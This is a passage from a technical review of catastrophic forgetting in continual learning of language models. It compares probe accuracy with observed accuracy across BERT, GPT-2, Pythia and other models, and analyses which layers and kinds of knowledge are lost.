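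Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, proposed a measure with a closer link to probes. They look for the matrix T that best maps the new representations back onto the old ones, and record the largest remaining error over all inputs x of the old task:

D = min over T of max over x ‖h_old(x) − T h_new(x)‖

If D is close to zero, then h_old(x) ≈ T h_new(x), so for any output layer C that worked on the old representation, the product CT works on the new one. A small D therefore implies little representation forgetting. Forgetting may also be small when D is large, because the error can come from a few unusual inputs or from details that the task does not need.

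*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tested such a linear translation on image networks. The translation restored most of the accuracy on the first task, but some of the accuracy loss remained under every training method except LwF. In those networks, misalignment explains much but not all of the forgetting.

### Relearning, and asking differently

Researchers still use the savings test that Hetherington and Seidenberg used in 1989. The test depends on comparing the old material with material that the model never learned but that is equally easy and looks equally familiar.

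In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a generative model with 1.5 billion parameters, on three groups of invented facts. Training stated the correct answer for the first group. For the second, the same names and answers appeared equally often but never together, and for the third, training stated a wrong answer. The model then trained on a stream of new facts before relearning the old ones. In all three runs, it relearned the first group faster than it learned the second, while the third group showed no advantage. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen. The model had only partly forgotten the first group, which gave those facts a head start when retraining began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. The test shows that a trace of the facts survives in the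 weights, but it can't show where.

Some tests of generative models require no training, such as measuring the probability a model assigns to a sentence that states the old fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses this test on facts that a model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer use to answer any test question. These facts still kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from the original training.

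Another test is to change the prompt. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) note in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a different prompt can bring back an ability that seemed lost. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), models with extra training on a narrow domain appeared to forget a great deal when asked questions in a chat format, largely because they replied with computer code in which the answer was hard to find. The measured forgetting was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples.

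If a prompt that does not give away the answer recovers the old knowledge, that is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, because prompting does not change the weights. Failure is weak evidence of loss, since another prompt might work. Prompting is of little use for testing a BERT classifier, which takes no instructions and can only choose among the classes in its output layer.

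## What do probes find inside BERT after several tasks in a row?

In 2023 Tao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five text classification datasets in a row, without replay, then froze the encoder and trained a new linear probe for each dataset. On average the probes classified 75% to 77% of the test texts correctly, close to the 79% BERT reached when trained on all five datasets together. In 2019 de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had trained BERT on the same sequences and tested it with its own output layer, which classified only 18.4% correctly.

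The datasets are AG News (news stories), Amazon and Yelp (reviews), DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) and Yahoo (questions in ten topics), each with 7,600 test texts. The next table shows the observed accuracy from the 2019 study and the probe accuracy from 2023, both averaged over the five datasets, for each of the four task orders.

| Order | Sequence of datasets | Observed accuracy (%) | Probe accuracy (%) |
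|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yelp, AG News, DBPedia, Amazon, Yahoo | 14.8 | 75.87 |
| 2 | DBPedia, Yahoo, AG News, Amazon, Yelp | 27.8 | 76.76 |
| 3 | Yelp, Yahoo, Amazon, DBPedia, AG News | 26.7 | 75.19 |
| 4 | AG News, Yelp, Amazon, Yahoo, DBPedia | 4.5 | 76.76 |

Order 4 has the lowest observed accuracy but ties for the highest probe accuracy, so the model's answers are a poor guide to the state of its encoder.

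Part of the gap between the two columns exists because only the probes are given the task's identity. BERT's own output layer has to choose among all 33 classes, even though Tao and colleagues call their setting task-incremental. When Mehta and colleagues gave BERT's own output layer the task's identity on these five datasets, they measured an average of 67.6%. The three averages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that most of the rise from 18% to 76% comes from knowing the task and from better initial learning, and that the new output layer adds less than ten points.

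### Following the encoder through the sequence

Tao and colleagues also tracked the encoder during training. They saved a checkpoint every 5,000 examples, for a total of 115 over a run of 575,000. For each checkpoint, they trained five probes, each on all 115,000 texts of its dataset.

They did this under five conditions. In four of them, the model replayed old examples after every 10,000, 30,000, 60,000 or 115,000 new ones, and in the fifth it replayed nothing. Each replay was 1% of the number of new examples since the last one, so the model replayed 100 old texts at a time in the first condition and 1,150, about once per dataset, in the fourth. The old texts came from a memory that kept a random 1% of everything the model had seen.

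In all five conditions, BERT kept most of its ability to encode a dataset after it was trained on others. Encoders trained with replay every 60,000 or 115,000 examples, or with no replay, did slightly worse than those with more frequent replay.

Replay made a far larger difference to the answers. In de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' experiment, replaying 100 old texts after every 10,000 new ones raised observed accuracy from 18.4% to 57.8%. Since the encoder hardly needed replay, it probably worked mainly by realigning the representations and the output layer. Tao and colleagues attribute the effect to the geometry of the representations, which without replay overlap between tasks but stay separate within each task.

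### How much of the learning survives?

A probe accuracy of 76%, against 79% for joint training, makes forgetting look smaller than it is, because a probe on BERT before any fine-tuning already averages 60.7%. This is the pretrained floor, so an encoder that had lost everything it learned from the five datasets could still score about 61%. Fine-tuning can add, and later training can destroy, the gap between this floor and the single-task ceiling of 78.8%, which is BERT's average when trained on each dataset alone.

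The retained share measures the result on that scale:

retained share = (probe accuracy at the end − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Tao and colleagues publish all three numbers but do not calculate the share. After order 1 the probes average 75.9%, so the share is (75.9 − 60.7) / (78.8 − 60.7) = 15.2 / 18.1, or about 84%. The table below repeats the calculation for each dataset and order, with the dataset's place in the sequence in brackets.

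| Dataset | Floor (%) | Ceiling (%) | Share, order 1 (%) | Share, order 2 (%) | Share, order 3 (%) | Share, order 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0 | 94.5 | 83 (2nd) | 80 (3rd) | 98 (5th) | 75 (1st) |
| Amazon | 42.3 | 62.4 | 72 (4th) | 97 (4th) | 83 (3rd) | 86 (3rd) |
| DBPedia | 86.6 | 99.3 | 98 (3rd) | 98 (1st) | 95 (4th) | 100 (5th) |
| Yahoo | 51.2 | 75.1 | 100 (5th) | 55 (2nd) | 68 (2nd) | 95 (4th) |
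| Yelp | 43.4 | 62.8 | 67 (1st) | 101 (5th) | 70 (1st) | 87 (2nd) |
| All five | 60.7 | 78.8 | 84 | 84 | 81 | 89 |
| Without the last dataset | – | – | 78 | 79 | 77 | 87 |

The average over all five datasets overstates how much the encoder retains, because it includes the last dataset in each order, which BERT has had no chance to forget. BERT always keeps close to 100% of the gain from fine-tuning on that dataset. Excluding it, BERT kept between 77% and 87% of the gain.

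The worst case is Yahoo in order 2. Its probe accuracy ended at 64.38%, between a floor of 51.17% and a ceiling of 75.08%, so about 55% of the gain remained. The error rate on Yahoo rose from 25% to 36%. The model clearly forgot some of what it had learned on Yahoo, even though the average for the same order is 84%.

The number of later tasks does not explain the differences. BERT kept 98% of its gain on DBPedia through four later datasets in order 2, but only 72% of its gain on Amazon after a single one in order 1. The content of the datasets probably matters more. BERT kept 97% of its Amazon gain in order 2, where the next dataset was Yelp, which has the same labels and similar texts. Training on Yelp may have refreshed or even added to what BERT knew about Amazon, and the percentage includes any such gains. In order 4, where Yelp and Amazon came back to back, BERT kept 86% or 87% on both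 despite two or three later datasets. In orders 1 and 3, where other datasets separated them, it kept only 67% and 70% on Yelp. Four orders are too few to establish a rule, and several other things change from one order to the next.

DBPedia seems almost unaffected, with shares of 95% or more everywhere. It is also the easiest of the five datasets, with even the untouched encoder reaching 86.6% on its 14 categories, so a high share can hide a noticeable change. In order 3, accuracy fell from a ceiling of 99.32% to 98.66%, which nearly doubled the number of errors.

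Small differences between the retained shares mean little. For order 2, the first measurement by Tao and colleagues gave an average probe accuracy of 76.76%, while the scores they list by dataset average 75.94%. Using the second figure instead of the first lowers the retained share from 89% to 84%. The floor is also a debatable baseline, because pretraining never made the CLS vector a good summary of a text. The large differences are harder to dismiss. On average over the old datasets, BERT lost between an eighth and a quarter of what it had learned, and in the worst case it lost almost half.

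### Smaller, larger and different models

Tao and colleagues ran the no-replay experiment with ten other pretrained models. Four are compressed versions of BERT, from tiny to medium, and one is the large BERT. The other five are RoBERTa, GPT-2, XLNet, ELECTRA and BART, which are about the size of the ordinary BERT but differ in design or pretraining. ELECTRA learned to detect words that another model had swapped in, and BART learned to restore damaged text. The table gives averages over the five datasets and four orders, calculated from the published scores.

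| Model | Floor (%) | End of sequence (%) | Ceiling (%) | Points below ceiling | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 56.9 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 8.7 | 52 |
| BERT-mini | 62.1 | 69.2 | 76.8 | 7.6 | 48 |
| BERT-small | 66.9 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 2.3 | 74 |
| BERT-medium | 66.7 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 3.3 | 70 |
| BERT (base) | 60.7 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 2.8 | 84 |
| BERT-large | 48.6 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 94 |
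| RoBERTa | 63.3 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 2.0 | 88 |
| ELECTRA | 58.5 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 4.2 | 80 |
| BART | 59.6 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 1.3 | 94 |
| GPT-2 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 2.0 | 78 |
| XLNet | 70.5 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 1.0 | 88 |

Within the BERT family, larger models generally kept more, and the trend is smoother after correcting two suspiciously low ceilings. BERT-large reached only 71.58% on Yahoo when trained on that dataset alone, less than the ordinary BERT, yet scored 75.83% on it at the end of order 1. BERT-small's ceiling on Amazon looks too low in a similar way. If the best score from any of the four sequences replaces each low ceiling, the six BERT models, from smallest to largest, kept 52%, 48%, 68% (BERT-small), 70%, 84% and 91% (BERT-large).

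Tao and colleagues conclude that all these models score well above their floors on probes, whatever the order of the tasks. The averages support this, but some individual results for the two smallest models do not. In order 2, BERT-tiny ended with 85.59% on DBPedia, the first dataset it had learned, against a floor of 85.66%. BERT-mini ended below its floor on both DBPedia (93.66% against 94.43%) and Yahoo (54.17% against 54.70%). In these cases, linear probes found no gain from fine-tuning.

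They also conclude that architecture makes no obvious difference among models of similar size. That holds for final probe accuracy, which lies between 75.3% and 78.0% for the six models of roughly BERT's size. The retained shares vary more, from 78% to 94%, partly because the floors differ. GPT-2 and RoBERTa each ended 2.0 points below their ceilings, but RoBERTa had gained 16 points through fine-tuning and kept 88% of them, while GPT-2 had gained only 9 and kept 78%. The two have nearly equal final accuracy, which would matter more to a developer who wants to reuse the encoder. The retained share is the better measure of how much new learning survives.

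Among models at least as large as BERT, ELECTRA lost the most points, although it has the highest ceiling of all 11 models. Its accuracy on Yahoo in order 2 dropped by 14.9 points, from 75.3% to 60.4%. Within order 2, every model in this group lost more on Yahoo than on any other task, with losses of between 3 and 15 points. For BERT, ELECTRA, BART and XLNet, this was the largest loss in any order, while BERT-large, RoBERTa and GPT-2 each lost more on Yelp in one of the other orders. The damage therefore depends partly on the order of the tasks as well as on the model.

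### Question answering

The classification results don't show whether the encoder's representations also survive in a task that requires representing each token, not just the whole text. Tao and colleagues tested this on the four question answering tasks from the 2019 study, again in four orders. Here, a probe is two new weight vectors, one for the start of the answer and one for the end.

They made the conditions harsher than in 2019 by using no replay and training BERT on 240,000 examples per task, drawn repeatedly from datasets less than half that size. At 16 examples per step, this took 15,000 steps per task, which they describe as enough to overfit every task. They saved a checkpoint every 1,250 steps, or 12 per task, and trained new start and end vectors on each checkpoint for all four tasks.

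The paper reports these results only as curves. After training moved on from a task, the probe's F1 score on that task dropped by a limited amount, while the original output layer's score fell much further, though not to zero. Tao and colleagues conclude that BERT keeps most of its knowledge in this harder kind of task too.

This comparison is cleaner than the one for classification in one respect, because the probe and the shared output layer choose among the same tokens of the same passage. The gap between them therefore cannot come from the probe having an easier choice, but it may come partly from specialisation. A probe trained on one dataset can adapt to its patterns, such as the usual length of an answer, while the shared output layer fits whichever dataset came last.

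### Fifteen tasks and a single probe

Zheng and colleagues (ACL 2024) used a longer sequence than five tasks and a harder probing test than separating four news topics. They split CLINC150 into 15 tasks and, after training the model on each one, trained a single probe to choose among all 150 classes. Like the model, the probe isn't given the task an example comes from.

Their main test used generative models: GPT-2 and several sizes of Pythia, a model family with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The largest Pythia model in the study has about 1.2 billion parameters outside its word embeddings. These models generate the name of a request's class as text, without a separate classification layer. The probe's input is the last word's vector after the last layer.

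Observed accuracy fell from about 98% after the first task to about 10% after the fifteenth. Linear-probe accuracy rose while the models learned the first task and barely declined after the second. The drop in observed accuracy is therefore much larger than any loss in the encoder, and this time the probe was not given the task's identity.

The next table gives the published scores for sequential fine-tuning, before and after the whole sequence of tasks. The scores are accuracy for CLINC150 and FewRel, and F1 averaged over classes for the other two datasets, which test entity recognition.

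| Model | Dataset | Observed at the end | Probe before the sequence | Probe after the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | CLINC150 | 9.3 | 91.05 | 91.08 |
| Pythia-410m | FewRel | 13.4 | 52.18 | 77.39 |
| GPT-2 (base) | CLINC150 | 1.3 | 83.71 | 85.28 |
| GPT-2 (large) | CLINC150 | 6.5 | 91.95 | 93.89 |
| BERT (base) | OntoNotes 5 | 4.4 | 52.89 | 71.93 |
| BERT (base) | I2B2 | 5.3 | 58.18 | 73.40 |

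(The GPT-2 rows come from models with a cosine output layer. For Pythia-410m on CLINC150, the paper prints an observed accuracy of 9.26% in one place and 12.26% in another.)

On CLINC150, Pythia-410m's probe accuracy was 91.05% before it had seen any of the tasks and 91.08% after all of them. Its encoder did not deteriorate, but it also learned nothing from the tasks that a probe could detect, so it had nothing to forget. The retained share is undefined here because the floor and the ceiling nearly coincide. The dataset is easy enough that even Pythia models that started from random weights reached high probe accuracy after the sequence. A flat probe curve on CLINC150 is therefore good evidence that the output caused the collapse, but weak evidence that an encoder can store 15 tasks one after another.

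### Relations and entities

FewRel is a better test. Each sentence mentions two things, and the model has to name the relation between them from a list of 80, which Zheng and colleagues split into eight tasks. Probe accuracy for Pythia-410m rose from 52.18% to 77.39% over the sequence, while observed accuracy ended at 13.4%. The model had therefore learned something it could lose, and most of it seems to have survived. LAMOL, a method in which the model writes imitations of old examples and trains on them again, reached a probe accuracy of 81.54%. If we use that figure as the missing ceiling, sequential fine-tuning kept about 86% of the possible gain.

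But this gain may not be knowledge about the eight tasks. Zheng and colleagues also tested SEQ*, a variant that freezes the encoder after a short period of training on the first task. Its probe accuracy on FewRel was 77.47%, about the same as the 77.39% of the encoder trained on all eight tasks, so the seven later tasks added nothing measurable. The encoder probably adapted to the form of the problem (a sentence, two marked entities, a relation) while learning the first ten relations, which also helped with the other 70. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the models learn no new knowledge about the later tasks in sequential fine-tuning.

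The stable curves in FewRel show that later training preserved a single early rise in probe accuracy. In the experiments of Tao and colleagues, each dataset raised BERT's own probe accuracy by 13 to 24 points, so the question was how much of each rise later training removed.

Zheng and colleagues report that BERT's observed accuracy on five sentence classification datasets ended close to the score of a model that gets only the last task right. The datasets include Banking77 (customers' questions to a bank), TACRED (relations like those in FewRel), and a set of topics that combines AG News, DBPedia and part of Yahoo.

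| Dataset | Tasks | Last task only (%) | BERT (base) (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 5 | 20.0 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| CLINC150 | 15 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Banking77 | 7 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| FewRel | 8 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| TACRED | 8 | about 12.5 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

BERT's linear-probe accuracy nevertheless held steady through the sequence, with no significant difference between the two sizes of BERT. The exception was BERT trained with a cosine output layer instead of an ordinary linear one, where probe accuracy fell significantly. The choice of output layer during training can therefore affect how stable the encoder is.

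In entity recognition, the model labels each word of a text, for example as part of a person's name or as no entity. The OntoNotes 5 dataset has 18 entity types, and I2B2, a set of medical records, has 16. On both, BERT learned eight types in the first task and two more in each later one. After the last task, BERT's own output layer scored an F1 of about 5, while the probe scored more than 70, well above the floor.

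Comparing sequential fine-tuning with other methods shows some loss inside the encoder. On OntoNotes 5, the probe score was 71.93 after sequential fine-tuning and 74.29 after SelfTrain, in which the previous model labels the old entity types in the new data. On I2B2, it was 73.40 after sequential fine-tuning and 76.40 after ExtendNER, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's predictions. Freezing the encoder early also gave higher scores than sequential fine-tuning, with 74.05 on OntoNotes 5 and 75.08 on I2B2. Sequential fine-tuning kept 89% of the best method's gain on OntoNotes 5 and 84% on I2B2. The true shares may be lower, because the best method may not have reached the highest possible score.

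Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix and attribute the lower probe scores to forgetting, which freezing the encoder or imitating the old model can reduce. In the main text, they claim more broadly that probe scores fell little or even improved in every setting, and that the forgetting must therefore come from the classifier. Both can be roughly true, because the encoder does lose two or three points, but this is small next to the nearly total loss in the answers.

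### The same test on current model families

The models in these studies are small and old by today's standards. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, applied the protocol of Zheng and colleagues to Llama and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. These larger models still gave wrong answers on earlier tasks. On TACRED, Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled 97.5% of the first task's test sentences right after learning that task, and none of them after learning one more.

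For the probe test, Kim and Choi trained Llama-3.2-1B on four tasks from the same dataset, using their own method, which limits how far the weights can move in directions that earlier tasks relied on. During a fifth task, they disabled this protection in some runs and left it on in others. Without the protection, accuracy on the first four tasks fell by 80 to 82 points when the model had to write out its answers. New probes on the unprotected model still separated the old classes nearly as well as probes on the protected one. But a probe carried over unchanged from the protected model failed on the unprotected one, so the representations had moved even though the old classes were still distinguishable.

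## Which layers and which kinds of knowledge suffer?

A probe for news topics measures one kind of loss, a decline in how well the encoder separates those topics. Later training can also damage the general knowledge that BERT gained in pretraining, such as grammar or the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A topic probe would probably miss that damage, because sorting news stories takes little grammar and few facts, but a developer who wants to train the model on further tasks may need that knowledge. Either loss may be worse in some of BERT's 12 layers than in others.

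### Probing every layer

Wu and colleagues used a prototype probe at every layer to locate BERT's losses on their sequences of small tasks. The probe assigned each test text to the class with the nearest prototype, using prototypes computed from the test texts themselves. AI-SCHOLAR's *Comparing Prior Learning Language Models In Continuous Learning*, a web article summarising the study, reports that the middle and final layers both showed forgetting and that replay reduced it in both. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) also cites the experiment as evidence of forgetting in BERT's upper and middle layers, so part of the loss arose inside the encoder.

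According to AI-SCHOLAR, ALBERT's hidden layers were more fragile than those of BERT and RoBERTa, possibly because all of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so training that changes the top layer also changes the bottom one. Replay improved both the last layer and the output layer of XLNet, but in RoBERTa and GPT-2 it mainly improved the output layer.

Prototype probes can exaggerate forgetting because they weight every entry of the representation equally. Suppose the prototypes of two classes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and only the second entry reliably separates the classes. A text from the second class with the vector (8, −1) lies at a squared distance of 53 from the wrong prototype and 81 from the right one, so the probe misclassifies it. A linear probe that uses only the second entry classifies it correctly. If later training spreads the vectors along entries that don't matter for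 the old task, prototype scores can fall while linear-probe scores hold steady.

### Why the upper layers change most

Ramasesh and colleagues' reset test suggested that forgetting in image networks comes mainly from the layers nearest the output, and a freezing experiment supported this. After the first task, they froze the lowest layers and trained only the rest on the second. Accuracy on the second task was almost as high as without freezing, so the network could reuse the lower layers unchanged.

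They then compared the directions in which each layer's representations vary most. Let the columns of V be the k main directions for one set of images and the columns of U those for another. The overlap is

S = (1/k) ‖VᵀU‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. S is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the lower layers, the overlap between the two tasks was high. In the upper layers, first-task images overlapped more with second-task images after the second round of training than with their own earlier representations. Ramasesh and colleagues describe this as the erasure of the first task's subspace.

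Linear probes showed less damage than the word "erasure" suggests. When Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment, probe accuracy in the last block of layers fell by less than six points. The overlap measure covers only the directions with the most variation, so it can miss a difference between two old classes that survives in a direction with little variation.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, studied BERT after training on a single task. They used three tasks:

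- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- SQuAD asks the model to find the answer to a question in a passage.
- Dependency parsing asks which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically.

One study measured how much fine-tuning changed a layer by taking 5,000 tokens and calculating the cosine between the layer's vectors for every pair of tokens, once in the pretrained model and once in the fine-tuned one. The correlation between the two sets of cosines is 1 if the layer's geometry has not changed.

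The lowest layers hardly changed in any of the three models. With MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84 with its pretrained version. With SQuAD, the model stayed close to the pretrained one through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. Parsing changed more of the network, starting at layer 4 or 5. Merchant and colleagues think much of the general pattern arises because the error signal weakens on its way down from the output during training.

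Freezing experiments confirmed that the tasks needed little change below the top layers. MNLI accuracy fell significantly only when freezing reached the last two layers, and SQuAD scores fell when three or fewer layers could still change. Parsing performance dropped after fewer layers had been frozen.

The size of the change also depended on the input text. The models fine-tuned on MNLI and SQuAD represented new texts from their own task very differently from the pretrained BERT, but treated Wikipedia sentences much as before. An old task's texts often differ from the new task's, and if the finding also holds for them, it would help explain why the old representations survive. However, the only text Merchant and colleagues tested from outside the fine-tuning task was similar to BERT's pretraining data.

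Other studies mostly agree that lower and middle layers are more stable. Szatkowski, Zheng and colleagues, in *Improving Continual Learning Performance and Efficiency with Auxiliary Classifiers*, found that intermediate representations forget less and proposed attaching extra classifiers to them. *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model that learned several languages in sequence using small added modules called replay adapters. Forgetting occurred mainly in the lower encoder layers, while the upper layers got better at earlier languages, an improvement the paper attributes to the adapters. The kind of task may also matter, since languages differ in words and spelling, which the lower layers of a transformer process first.

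### Grammar mostly survives one round of fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues also tested what the fine-tuned encoders still captured about language. They froze each encoder and trained a small neural network, called a probe, on its representations for each of eight skills. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on BERT's word vectors before any layer had added context. The table gives F1 scores, and the last three columns show the change in points after fine-tuning.

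| Skill | Without context | Pretrained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.5 | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 60.2 | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Grammatical links between words | 79.9 | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Type of entity | 89.6 | 96.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Who did what to whom | 79.3 | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
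| Words for the same thing | 89.9 | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Properties of participants | 78.1 | 84.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relation between two things | 58.8 | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that there was no catastrophic forgetting of linguistic knowledge. They call the losses comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about 0.7 points. That is true of most MNLI scores, but the largest SQuAD losses exceed this variation.

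The losses are easier to judge as a share of what context adds to the score. Context raised BERT's score for "who did what to whom" by 13.6 points, and fine-tuning on SQuAD removed 2.9 of them, or 21%. It removed between 14% and 17% of the gain for parts of speech, grammatical links, entity types and which words refer to the same thing. These losses are modest, but they come from fine-tuning on a single task.

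A probe trained before fine-tuning can fail merely because the representation has moved. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) separates this effect from real loss with probes that predict a word's semantic class. It applies probes trained on pretrained BERT to a fine-tuned BERT, then trains new probes on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning strongly affected the top layers, but the effect was weaker with the new probes, so some of the apparent loss was only movement. The new probes did not recover everything. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech labels, the new probe for layer 11 scored 0.735, which is 0.100 below the score on pretrained BERT.

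### Facts suffer more

BERT retained factual knowledge less well. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Germany is [MASK]", and counted how often its top prediction was correct. BERT's own word predictor reads only the last layer, so they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor for each layer on Wikipedia text.

They compared the pretrained BERT with five fine-tuned versions. Two were trained to answer questions, one on SQuAD and the other on a version of SQuAD with added unanswerable questions. One was trained on MS MARCO to rank passages by relevance to a search query. The other two continued BERT's original training task of predicting hidden words, one on the text of SQuAD and the other on the text of MS MARCO. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on T-REx, a collection of 34,017 statements covering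 41 types of relation.

| Model | Last layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 29 | 34 |
| Passage ranking | 23 | 29 |
| Hidden words, SQuAD text | 15 | 23 |
| Hidden words, MS MARCO text | 14 | 21 |
| Question answering, harder SQuAD | 10 | 19 |
| Question answering, original SQuAD | 6 | 15 |

Even the pretrained BERT loses some facts in its upper layers. At layer 10, it correctly completed a sentence about Rocky Balboa's birthplace with "Philadelphia", but at the last layer that answer ranked 26th. Fine-tuning made the problem worse. All the models contained about the same amount of knowledge up to layer 6 and diverged above it, which agrees with the similarity measurements of Merchant and colleagues.

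Lower layers make up for only part of the loss in the last layer. Training on the original SQuAD cut correct answers in the last layer from 29% to 6%, and correct answers in any layer from 34% to 15%. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that part of this drop might come from the method, because the fine-tuned encoder no longer produces vectors suited to predicting words. But the two models that kept training on word prediction do not have this mismatch, and they still lost about a third of the facts across all layers. The model trained on MS MARCO retained slightly less than the one trained on SQuAD, even though MS MARCO has about 8.8 million passages and SQuAD only about 500 articles.

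Both groups fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, but Merchant and colleagues found grammar largely intact, while the other group found that most facts could no longer be retrieved from the last layer. The grammar probes were trained on labelled examples of each skill, so they could adapt to a changed representation. The word predictors were trained on general text and had to retrieve each fact without such examples. The difference in results therefore reflects both the kind of knowledge and the difficulty of the test.

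### General knowledge over a sequence of tasks

In *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured general knowledge as models learned several tasks. They trained BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa on four or six tasks in six orders. The tasks included MNLI, Yelp reviews, Yahoo questions and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The models were given the task's identity at test time.

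Their first measure, generality destruction (GD), compares how well the model learns each new task with how well a fresh copy would learn it:

GD = (1/(N−1)) Σ (R*(m) − R(m,m)), for m from 2 to N

R(m,m) is accuracy on task m right after the model has learned it in the sequence, R*(m) is the accuracy of a pretrained model trained on that task alone, and N is the number of tasks. GD measures how much worse the model learns new tasks, not how much it remembers of old ones.

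The other two measures use probes on the last layer. Syntactic forgetting is the relative fall in accuracy on four tests of sentence structure, such as whether two neighbouring words have swapped places or whether the subject is plural. Semantic forgetting is the same measure on three other tests, including whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both compare accuracy after each task with that of the pretrained model, then average the falls. The table averages the published results over the six orders.

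| Model | GD (points) | Syntactic forgetting (%) | Semantic forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| DistilBERT | 1.2 | 17.0 | 9.7 |
| ALBERT | 2.4 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| RoBERTa | 1.1 | 18.4 | 9.7 |

BERT lost much less knowledge than the other three models, and all four lost more syntactic than semantic knowledge. The losses had little practical effect. RoBERTa lost 18% of its probe accuracy on sentence structure, but it scored only 1.1 points lower on new tasks than a fresh copy and remained the most accurate of the four. Presumably, fine-tuning can rebuild any lost knowledge that a new task needs, or the task may not need it.

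The order of tasks mattered too. In one order, BERT learned Yahoo, Yelp, MNLI and then CoLA. Its scores on most of the seven tests fell step by step over the first three tasks, mainly in layers 6 to 12. Training on CoLA then restored some of the lost knowledge, and on two tests of sentence structure the scores ended above those of the pretrained BERT. In the reverse order, CoLA came first and raised all seven scores, and the later tasks then lowered them. GD for BERT was 0.67 in the first order and 0.37 in the second.

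Protecting old tasks does not necessarily protect general knowledge. Without protection, BERT's average accuracy at the end of the sequence was between 43% and 58%, depending on task order. Replay raised it to between 65% and 69%, but also increased syntactic and semantic forgetting. In the first task order, GD rose from 0.67 to 1.6. LwF, in a version that penalises drift in the representations, preserved general knowledge better than plain fine-tuning but made new tasks harder to learn, so GD rose as well. DERPP, which adds a penalty to replay, achieved the best final accuracy and the lowest GD.

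### How partial damage fits with high probe scores

These losses are compatible with the high last-layer scores that Tao and colleagues measured on old tasks. Their probes tested for topics, ratings and answers in a passage, none of which requires BERT to recall a birthplace from memory. The lower half of the network, which changes least, also still passes much the same information to the layers above. Even on those tasks, BERT lost about an eighth to a quarter of what fine-tuning had added.

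Luo and colleagues' results suggest that how well BERT retains an old task depends on which tasks follow it. They probed BERT for Yahoo's question topics throughout the first task order. The scores stayed above those of the pretrained BERT after training on Yelp but fell slightly below them after CoLA, so BERT had lost everything it had gained on Yahoo. CoLA's labels depend on whether a sentence is well formed, whatever its topic, so training on them would not help preserve the distinction between topics. In the reverse order, the probe scores for CoLA declined through MNLI, Yelp and Yahoo but stayed above those of the pretrained model.

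## Why do answers fail when representations survive?

A weight vector scores its class correctly only while it keeps roughly the same position relative to that class's representations. Training on a new task can move the old classes' weight vectors, the representations of old texts, or both. Either change can make every old answer wrong even though the encoder still separates the old classes.

### How a new class lowers the scores of old ones

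Suppose a model trains on a text from a new class n. The text has the representation h, and the model gives each class c the score s_c = w_c · h and the probability p_c. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class:

L = −log p_n = −s_n + log Σ_c exp(s_c)

Raising the score of an old class a increases L at the rate p_a. Raising the score of n changes L at the rate p_n − 1, which is negative. Each score changes with its weight vector at the rate h, so the gradients are

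∂L/∂w_a = p_a h and ∂L/∂w_n = −(1 − p_n) h

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

w_a ← w_a − η p_a h

w_n ← w_n + η (1 − p_n) h

The old class a is the wrong answer for every text in the new task, so every step pushes w_a away from the new text's representation, in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to a. Without replay, no text pushes w_a back.

For an old text with representation h′, the same step changes the score of a by −η p_a (h · h′) and the score of n by η (1 − p_n)(h · h′). The step would not affect the old text if h and h′ were perpendicular, but they seldom are. The pretrained models that Zheng and colleagues examined produce representations in a narrow cone, and Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* that representations in generative models typically have positive dot products. A step that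 teaches the model a new class therefore usually lowers the old classes' scores on old texts too.

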